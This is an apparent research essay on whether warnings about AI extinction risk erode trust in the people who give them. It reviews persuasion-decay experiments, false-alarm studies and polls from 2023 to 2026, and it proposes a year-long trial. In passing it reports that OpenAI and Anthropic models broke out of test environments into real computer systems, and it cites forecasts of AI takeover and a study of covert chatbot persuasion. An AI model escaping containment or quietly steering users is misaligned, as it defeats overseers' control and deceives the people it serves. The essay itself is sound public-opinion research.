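An experiment in May 2024 tested a warning about AI's present harms against a control group. 877 Americans read a mock news article about the dangers of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered support for developing AI by 0.67. It also reduced trust in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22 points, so warnings about present harms can have unwanted effects too.

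That experiment had no extinction article, so it cannot show which theme would have raised support for regulation more. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They could not apply this rule to the group that had no article, so the groups may have become less alike.

### Whether a stronger theme wins the same laws

A campaigner who wants to prevent extinction gains from a message about jobs or children only if it leads to laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it can. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might produce mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that legislators might pass only age limits for chatbots. Similarly, anxiety about jobs could lead only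 to funding for retraining, which would do nothing to keep advanced AI under control.

The LessWrong essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Campaigning after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, contributed to a broad law that the government has since extended to AI chatbots. This case shows that concern about one harm can lead to wider regulation, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight. The essay says its "least proven claim" is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for the most advanced AI.

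Campaigners may be able to combine themes. Engagious recommends starting with current problems and ending with catastrophe. A best-worst survey presents each message separately, so it cannot test whether a passage on extinction strengthens or weakens a case that begins with jobs. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same message about jobs, adding the extinction passage for a random half, and asking everyone whether they support retraining schemes, age limits and mandatory safety tests.

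## Judging how long effects last and what repetition does

If effects measured minutes after reading fade within days, experiments on AI messages overstate both the good and the harm a warning does. But they may understate the harm if repetition, opponents' replies or failed forecasts add to it.

No published experiment on extinction warnings appears to have surveyed participants again at a later date. Johanna asked about people's plans for the next six months, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from before and after a single talk. The closest AI study with a later survey seems to be *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a software extension that warns people about the risks of chatbots as they use them. In the follow-up, participants described in their own words whether their trust in chatbots' answers had changed since before the study. Their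 responses rely on memory and concern trust in chatbots, not in the people who warn about them. Evidence on how long effects last therefore has to come from research on other topics.

### How fast persuasion fades

Alan Gerber and other political scientists tested this by randomly varying when and how heavily television adverts for Rick Perry, then the governor of Texas, ran in different parts of the state. They published the results in 2011, and J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, has summarised them.

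In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested longer arguments. They randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none, and surveyed them again over the following month. Morton (2018) reports in *Weird Science* that 3,567 people enrolled online.

Three newer studies used conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers had people talk with an AI system or a skilled human persuader, then contacted them again months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, included a side test in which a chatbot gave some people a favourable view of social media and others a balanced one. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an attempt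 to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong.

| Study | Message | First effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television adverts | +4.73 percentage points for Perry | −0.17 points the next week |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper opinion piece | About 0.5 points on a 7-point scale | About half as large after 10 days, then little change to day 30 |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Conversation with AI | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 points months later |
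| The same study | Conversation with a human persuader | 7.3 percentage points | 0.4 points months later |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | Conversation about social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Reflective conversation with AI | 0.187 scale points | 0.187 after 14 days |

The last result looks like an exception to the pattern of effects fading over time, but the study was too small to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the change between the two surveys runs from −0.092 to +0.091, so the effect could have shrunk by almost half.

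The opinion pieces are the best evidence that an argument's effect can last. According to Yale University's *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), their effect halved in the first ten days, but about half of the original effect still remained on day 30. Only an eighth would have remained if it had kept halving every ten days. Some readers may have forgotten the argument within days while others adopted it as their own opinion.

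An opinion piece gives reasons that a reader can remember and repeat, which may explain why its effect outlasted that of the adverts. But the adverts ran during an election campaign and concerned a politician whom Texans already knew, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length or argument. Extinction warnings range from headlines to books, and these studies don't give a single rate of decay that fits them all.

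They also measured opinions on subjects such as policies and politicians. A loss of trust in a messenger could fade at a different rate from a gain in support for the messenger's cause.

### A worked example of decay and repetition

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a warning raises support for AI regulation by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect halves every ten days. Sixty days contain six halvings, so the remaining effect is:

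0.25 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.004 points

Now suppose people read a similar warning every week, and the effects add up. After seven days, 2^(−7/10), or about 62%, of any effect remains. The total just after each reading rises towards a ceiling, at which each new warning only replaces what faded during the week:

0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = about 0.65 points

The total reaches 0.56 by the fourth reading, so most of the rise happens in the first month. Once it reaches its ceiling, it drops to about 0.40 before each new warning. If the warnings stop, the total falls to about 0.01 after sixty days, because under these assumptions repetition makes the effect larger but doesn't make it fade more slowly.

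The same arithmetic applies to trust. If each warning lowered trust in the messenger by 0.05 points, most experiments would miss the loss. The total loss after a year of weekly warnings would depend almost entirely on how long each loss lasted.

| Time for a loss of trust to halve | Total loss just after the 52nd weekly warning |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.13 points |
| 30 days | 0.33 points |
| 100 days | 0.97 points |
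| Never | 2.60 points |

If support fades in days but distrust lasts for months, a campaign could look successful in every one-session experiment and still damage its reputation. The reverse is also possible, since people may forget that a speaker annoyed them but remember the argument.

The assumption that effects add up is the weakest part of the example. A tenth reading of the same argument may persuade readers less than the first because they have already accepted or rejected it, or it may irritate them more. The table shows why researchers need to measure how long distrust lasts, but it doesn't predict the result.

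### Repeated messages in ordinary life

The main experiment by Velez and colleagues comes close to testing repetition. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, it began arguing against a randomly chosen group's individual opinions of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single conversation openly devoted to the subject.

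Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up, but participants received very little of the treatment. Only 60% had at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Participants averaged 3.0 such conversations if the chatbot argued for the policy and 1.8 if it argued against it. If the whole effect came from people who saw a mention, it averaged about 0.06 standard deviations among them, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

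The experiment is therefore weak evidence against repetition and stronger evidence that messages seldom reach people who haven't been told to read them. A survey experiment on extinction warnings shows every participant the text, but a newspaper reader can skip it. Across the whole public, both the persuasion and any backlash from a single article should be smaller than such experiments suggest.

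Years of repetition can have a larger effect. *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion* examines hostility to the European Union in England, using Merseyside's boycott of the *Sun* over the newspaper's coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. The boycott reduced exposure to the *Sun* for a reason unrelated to Europe, so the researchers could compare Merseyside with similar places. They concluded that a campaigning tabloid could shape public opinion in the long run. A newspaper that people choose to buy every day has more influence over them than an occasional warning from a stranger, but the case shows that an effect can be too slow for a short experiment to find.

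Repetition can also make an unfamiliar message more acceptable. In *Gambling products are designed to be addictive* (2026), people rated messages critical of the gambling industry more favourably when they appeared later in a random sequence. Everyone saw the messages in one sitting, so the result may not hold for messages spread over months.

Past repetition causes a further problem for experiments on AI. By 2026 the public had heard extinction warnings for three years, so a control group that reads nothing in the survey has heard them elsewhere. The experiment measures the effect of one more warning. If earlier warnings had already reduced trust in the messengers, trust would be lower in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the drop.

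### Answers from rival speakers

Most of the AI experiments showed people a warning without a rebuttal. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) ran two experiments that varied the order and timing of competing political messages. When people received both sides together, the messages tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

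People who thought carefully about the first message, however, tended to keep the opinion they had formed. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman likewise found that people motivated to form strong opinions at the start tended to defend them against later opposing arguments.

The gain measured after one reading of an extinction warning may therefore disappear once a sceptic replies. The sceptic can also choose when to reply, as David Sacks did after the disappointing release of GPT-5. Readers who had studied the case for concern would probably resist such a reply better than those who had seen only a headline. However, the two researchers measured opinions on issues, so their results don't show whether an attack on a speaker's record fades as an argument about policy does.

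### False alarms in weather warnings

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company, and on each of 60 nights they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%, since 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

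Most students also received advice from a computer, which recommended salt when the chance of a freeze reached a threshold. The threshold differed between groups, and lower thresholds produced more false alarms. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results for the 354 students in the analysis.

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
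|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never received it. Compliance was lowest at the two extreme thresholds. At 10% the computer raised too many false alarms, and at 40% it failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes, which may have made its advice seem useless. A forecaster who warns only when almost certain can therefore lose influence too.

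Trust fell as false alarms became more common. It was 0.30 points lower, or about 0.3 standard deviations, at the 10% threshold than at the 20% threshold, which produced nine fewer false alarms. But students who saw forecasts without advice rated their trust at 2.37 on average, almost the same as the 2.33 in the group with the most false alarms. This comparison suggests that frequent false alarms cancelled the trust gained from better advice but did not reduce trust below the level without advice. Only about 30 students received no advice, so the margin of error is nearly 0.4 points either way, and a modest backlash remains possible.

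The experiment also supports the reply that a warning can be sound even if the event doesn't happen. Warnings issued at the 20% threshold were the best advice available, yet 64% of them were false alarms. A warning about an unlikely but damaging event should usually be a false alarm.

Whether an audience accepts this may depend on how the forecaster presents it. Half the students who received advice also saw the probability of a freeze. Their trust averaged 2.74, against 2.49 for those who saw the advice alone, and they followed the advice more often. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms had no significant effect on either measure.

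Showing the probability gave only limited protection, though. At the 20% threshold, trust was 0.41 points higher among students who saw the probability, but at the 10% threshold, where false alarms were most common, it was only 0.09 points higher. With about 40 students in each group, the difference between thresholds could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with the same task, LeClerc found that when the less accurate forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved.

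People facing real danger may be more forgiving of false alarms than the students were. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane were willing to evacuate again. The evacuees knew that hurricanes happen, and the students saw 18 freezes in about an hour, but someone who warns of extinction can't cite comparable warnings that came true.

### Forecasts of catastrophe that come due

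*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examines 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, which are closer to extinction warnings. The earliest was made in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the disaster, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the 79 predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, compared with 21 years for later ones.

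Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of such failures can undermine trust in the underlying science. This is a plausible inference, but they studied only the forecasts and their visibility online and did not study the audience. Americans still rate climate scientists highly, which is some evidence against a severe loss of trust, although many of the boldest forecasts came from people who were not scientists.

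They also point out that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts that fail. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten separate dangers a 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance that humanity survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but anyone alive afterwards to judge the forecaster will have seen ten warnings and no disaster. A run of failed forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the warnings were unsound, though the public may still treat it as proof. The argument applies less well to a loss of human control over AI, which people could survive and recognise.

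Some AI warnings now include dates. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation statement mentioned the end of the decade. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that alone won't show that Christiano was wrong, because a high risk is not a certainty. But a listener who takes "high" to mean 80% will see a much worse failure than one who takes it to mean 20%. The weather experiments suggest that giving a number would help somewhat.

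A one-session experiment ends before a forecast's date arrives, but researchers could show people an old forecast that failed and then measure their trust in the forecaster. This would test how people react to learning of the failure, but not how they react after worrying about the date for three years or hearing opponents repeatedly bring up the failure.

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to also make smaller, shorter-term predictions, so that audiences can judge their accuracy before being asked to believe a large one. For AI, a researcher might forecast when models can complete a certain task or evade a certain safety test. This would give the researcher a chance to demonstrate accuracy publicly, but it would also create more opportunities for public mistakes.

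Caution about dates has a drawback too. Among the climate forecasts, those that didn't mention uncertainty tended to appear in more search results, and 81% of scientists' forecasts mentioned it, compared with less than half of other people's. If the same happens with AI, the public will mostly remember the boldest dates, and may hold them against researchers who never gave one.

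## What polls since 2023 add, and what they leave open

The experiments last minutes, but pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI since the spring of 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen sharply among liberals and stayed level among conservatives, and large majorities favoured safety rules. This is fairly good evidence against a large general backlash, which should have reduced concern and support for regulation as the warnings multiplied. The polls can't rule out smaller losses of concern or support, because too much else changed in the same three years.

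### Concern about extinction from 2023 to 2026

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, since most surveys capture a single moment. One exception is a question the polling firm YouGov asks about how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023, and YouGov put the figure at 43% that November. It was 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov then reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June.

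The early drop in concern looks like a backlash against the warnings, but it may only reflect fading attention to AI. Concern fell by 10 points in the 20 months after the first poll, too much for sampling error to explain. That poll came eight weeks before the Center for AI Safety's statement, but less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, when AI was getting heavy news coverage. The warnings continued in 2025, and concern rose again.

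YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If each poll included about 300 people from each group, roughly what a sample of 1,100 would contain, the margin of error on each change would be about 8 points. The rise among liberals is far larger than that, while the data for conservatives would fit anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 7.

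The polls show no trade-off with concern about present harms either. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points, and the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%.

Support for regulation is high, but pollsters have asked about it in too many different ways for their results to show a trend. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

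Fox News asked voters in both 2023 and 2026 whether they were confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly, a question close to perceived efficacy. The share who were confident went from 39% to 36%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chance could easily produce a change that small. Most voters already doubted the government in 2023, so the warnings can't have caused much of that doubt since then.

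### How the wording changes the answer

Two headlines from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Six months later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

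Timing is part of the explanation, because Guingrich and Graziano questioned their 402 participants in June 2023, long before their article appeared. Some participants had also just spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot, which may have made AI seem harmless.

Poll results also depend on wording. A person can see a moderate risk of catastrophe and still disagree with a blunt statement about worrying that AI will take over. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents to the Politico poll considered the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The majority depends on including those who chose "moderate", since the other two groups total 37%.

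Two polls taken eleven days apart in April 2023 show how much question wording can matter. YouGov asked people how concerned they were about extinction from AI, and Rethink Priorities later asked 2,444 Americans how likely it was.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
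| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

YouGov's question, like Hoes and Gilardi's capability question, mixes probability with severity, so people can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely. Some people will also say that almost any danger on a list is real. In another 2023 YouGov poll, 25% of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The level of concern in any single poll is therefore not very informative, and only changes in answers to the same question can be evidence for or against a backlash.

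Landymore describes the 17% who were "almost certain" as fatalistic, but the question was not about whether anyone could prevent the disaster. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue. Many Americans evidently think something can be done, though the published results do not show how the 17% answered the question about pausing.

### Coxon's resignation and other causes

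Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported the call.

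Public First, a London research company, began the Politico poll on 13 September. About half of the 2,064 respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can apparently distrust executives in general and still think they are sincere about this danger. Neither poll shows whether the warnings changed the executives' reputations, because there are no earlier results for comparison.

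Quinnipiac found in late September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The resignation and the uproar that followed therefore seem to have had little effect on general attitudes to AI. Concern about extinction may have changed more. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the week's warnings.

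Even a clear rise in September would not show that the warnings caused it. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Such incidents can frighten people who have never heard of Coxon, and can also make warnings more believable to those who have heard them.

Growing use of AI may also have raised concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If 20% of Americans have since gone from never using AI to using it often, and now worry as much as frequent users did in 2023, concern would have risen by about 5 points (0.20 × 26) even without any warnings.

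Fear for jobs explains less of the rise in early 2025. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose. Fear for jobs could have contributed later. By early 2026, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

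These other causes make the polls poor evidence that warnings work, and also weaken the case that warnings do no harm. If break-outs and better models alone would have raised concern by 15 points, and irritating warnings lowered it by 5, the polls would show a rise of 10. They would show a fall in concern only if the backlash were larger than the rise from other causes.

### The gap between liberals and conservatives

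A rising average, like the average effect in an experiment, can hide a group that has stopped listening to the warnings. American conservatives are about as concerned about extinction as they were in 2023, while liberals have become more worried. A movement that needs votes from both parties might reasonably count this as a drawback. The size of the gap depends on the question. The first row below repeats YouGov's figures. The others come from YouGov's March 2026 survey about technology in general, the Politico poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Annenberg's survey.

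| Question | Date | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | September 2026 | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Concerned that a technology will end humanity | March 2026 | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
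| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI | February–March 2026 | Democrats 50% | Republicans 32% | 18 |

There is some reason to blame the warnings. Conservatives lived through the same incidents and advances in AI, so something else must explain why they reacted differently. One possible explanation is who gave the warnings. In Engagious' dial tests, liberals found the executives' warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Sanders, one of the best-known politicians to take up the cause, is also unlikely to win over Republicans.

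The gap over jobs is the best evidence against this explanation. It is as wide as the gap over extinction, and Annenberg measured it months before Coxon resigned. The parties also differ in their general opinion of AI. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Conservatives may be less worried about extinction because they like AI more, or because a president they support promotes it. An undated study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, so the division may be recent or depend on which concerns the questions cover.

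Party leaders have encouraged it. When asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, Trump answered, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later he called the fears a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). These statements came too late to explain the gaps in the surveys from early 2026, though the administration already opposed AI regulation before he made them.

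Party cues and warnings are also not fully separate causes. Trump was responding to a week of warnings, so they may have provoked the cue that then put Republicans off. If so, campaigners who issue warnings would still lose Republican support, even if no conservative disliked the warnings themselves.

So far many Republicans have not followed the cue. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. It also found that only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, although 77% approved of his performance as president. "Safety" is an easy answer to choose in a survey, but Trump voters in the Politico poll also leaned towards a pause, by 44% to 40%.

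All these polls surveyed a new sample each time, so they did not track how individuals' views changed. The figure for conservatives could have stayed level while some became worried and a similar number stopped worrying, perhaps because they had tired of the warnings. People also change their politics, and some worried conservatives may now call themselves moderates.

### Officials, funders and journalists

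Polls of the public provide almost no evidence about access to power. Congress has 535 members in a country of roughly 270 million adults, so only about 4 in every 1,000 random samples of 2,000 adults would include a member. Even then, that member's answer would count the same as anyone else's. An advocate could therefore lose the trust of a committee chair, a large donor and the editors of two newspapers without changing any figure in this section.

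The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that people from the movement found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Years of warnings therefore did not shut the movement out completely, although the money may have helped some of its people get in.

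Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that the money behind the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. Hickok thinks this has weakened the response to AI's effects on civil rights. If so, work on present harms has suffered in a way that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect. This is one advocate's judgement, however, and Hickok blames the funding of both camps, not extinction warnings alone.

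The movement has recently turned from elites to the general public, sponsoring videos and training content creators. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research to inform policymakers, said the reason was that there was now plenty of research but too few people to explain it to the public.

### The label "doomer"

Opponents have used the word "doomer" to dismiss people who warn of extinction in several documented cases:

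- Super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump applied it to the AI safety community, which they accused of impeding progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.
- David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. After Coxon's posts, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop".
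- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Lehane's accusation could do particular damage, because it gives officials a reason to avoid advocates whether or not they believe the forecasts.

No published study appears to have tested whether the label lowers trust in the people it describes, and the polls address this only indirectly. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge over Democrats on handling AI. Trump's dismissal of the warnings had therefore not obviously hurt the party. But most of the public, including most Trump voters, saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity.

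Among officials, the label may result from opposition more than it causes it. Sacks and the super PACs want fewer restrictions on AI companies and would have reason to attack advocates of regulation whatever they were called. In complaining about consumer sentiment, Sacks also assumes that the warnings persuaded people. An official who agrees with him could shut advocates out because the public finds them credible.

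## Designing a study that could detect a lasting cost

In a study that could detect a lasting loss of trust, people would see several warnings from a named person and answer questions for a year afterwards. A comparison group would read something harmless by the same person. The design below would need about 26,700 recruits, mainly because it is meant to detect a very small loss.

### Choosing the texts and the messengers

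The study has four main arms, or groups. Each participant reads texts made of two passages of equal length.

| Arm | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction from AI | History of computing |
| Present harms | Biased software, misinformation or job loss | History of computing |
| Both | Extinction from AI | Biased software, misinformation or job loss |
| Unrelated | History of computing | History of computing |

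The passages on computing let the combined text include both warnings in full without being longer than the others. Comparing the extinction arm with the unrelated arm tests for backlash. The present-harms arm shows whether a warning about AI lowers trust in the messenger even when it doesn't mention extinction. Comparing the present-harms arm with the combined arm shows whether a campaign about jobs or bias loses trust by adding a warning of extinction.

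The unrelated texts also name the messenger, so that every participant can rate that person. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) used a similar control group in an experiment with 4,260 Americans. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and the rest read about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations.

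A computer assigns the messenger separately from the text, so every text appears under every name. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used a similar design with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI could save energy in buildings, others read that it could use as much electricity as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. The texts credited either scientists or the news media but were otherwise almost identical.

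The content of the texts mattered far more than their source. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable texts raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable texts lowered it by 29.4. The source significantly affected only one of many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge.

That result doesn't show that warnings are harmless to the messenger. The texts named no individual whose reputation could suffer, and Brodeur and colleagues report only how much people trusted scientists and news media before reading the texts. The new study should give the messenger's name and a one-line biography with every text, then ask participants about that person afterwards.

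The messengers should be several AI researchers and several leaders of campaign groups. They should be real people who agree to sign every text, because participants could expose an invented expert with a quick search. Celebrities are also unsuitable, because many people have already made up their minds about them. Each participant should read texts from the same messenger throughout the study.

### Choosing the questions

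| Outcome | Sample question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: honesty | How honest is [name] when speaking in public? | 0–100 |
| Trust: competence | How well does [name] understand AI? | 0–100 |
| Willingness to listen on a new subject | Whose guide to avoiding online fraud would you like to read? | [Name]'s, a consumer group's, a news site's, or none |
| Perceived efficacy | If the law required safety tests for advanced AI, how well would they protect people? | 0–100 |
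| Fatalism | Do you agree that the future of AI is settled, whatever anyone does now? | 0–100 |
| Concern about present harms | How concerned are you about employers using biased software to choose whom to hire? | 0–100 |
| An act with a cost | How much of your $5 bonus would you give to a group campaigning for AI safety laws? | $0–$5 |

The main result should compare the extinction arm with the unrelated arm on the average of honesty and competence scores after twelve months. The researchers should register this choice in advance and also report the two scores separately.

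For the ratings, the researchers could copy the questionnaire from a large American study of trust in climate scientists. Its sliders stay blank until the respondent clicks, so no starting position suggests an answer.

The offer of a guide tests whether lower trust weakens the effect of what the messenger says later. In Zhang's experiment, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines and new COVID-19 variants, and the endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points. Trust ratings can also miss a loss. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot quietly argued against their views trusted the platform about as much as the control group did, but were 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using it.

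The donation goes to the cause rather than the messenger. If donations rise while trust in the messenger falls, the campaign is gaining support in a way that damages the messenger's reputation, and the study will measure both effects.

### Setting the schedule

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 0 | Everyone answers all the questions |
| Weeks 1–8 | Everyone reads one text a week, inside a newsletter on several subjects |
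| 1 month after the last text | First follow-up wave |
| 2 months after | Half of each arm reads a rival message, and a fifth arm learns of a failed forecast |
| 6 months after | Second follow-up wave |
| 12 months after | Third follow-up wave |

Eight texts allow irritation or distrust to build up, and the delayed follow-ups measure how much of it remains. The rival message is an article by a sceptic who argues that AI doesn't threaten human survival. It shouldn't mention the messenger, because people in the unrelated arm don't know that the messenger has warned of anything. The article arrives after the first follow-up, so that wave measures the effect of the warnings alone, and later waves show whether the article changes that effect.

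Participants in the fifth arm read the same texts as those in the extinction arm, then learn that an earlier warning by the same messenger gave a date and did not come true. The failed warning must be real, so the researchers can choose only messengers who have made one. Any later gap between the two arms measures the effect of learning about the failure.

The researchers should secure funding for the last wave before the study begins. Velez and colleagues had planned to repeat their final survey four weeks later, but cancelled the repeat because the effect in the first one was so small. Cancelling for that reason would be a mistake here, since trust may start to fall only after a sceptic replies or a forecast fails.

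### Fixing the smallest loss that matters

Before collecting data, researchers have to decide how large a loss of trust in a messenger would matter. Otherwise, once they have seen the result, critics can call any loss serious and campaigners can call it trivial.

One way to choose is to start from how many readers the messenger would lose. Among Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, a fall in trust of 0.85 standard deviations accompanied a 14.2-point fall in requests for *Nature*'s article. If the relationship is proportional, a fall in trust of 0.05 standard deviations would mean a drop in requests of about 0.8 points, or one reader in every 120 people. A 2-point drop would correspond to a fall in trust of about 0.12 standard deviations. The conversion is rough, because an endorsement in a presidential election may affect trust and reading differently from a warning about AI.

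A limit of 0.05 suits warnings that reach a whole country, where one person in 120 is a large number. With the sample calculated below, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.035 standard deviations to each side of the estimate. The researchers could then register how they will read each result:

| Estimated change in trust | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.135 to −0.065 | A loss large enough to matter |
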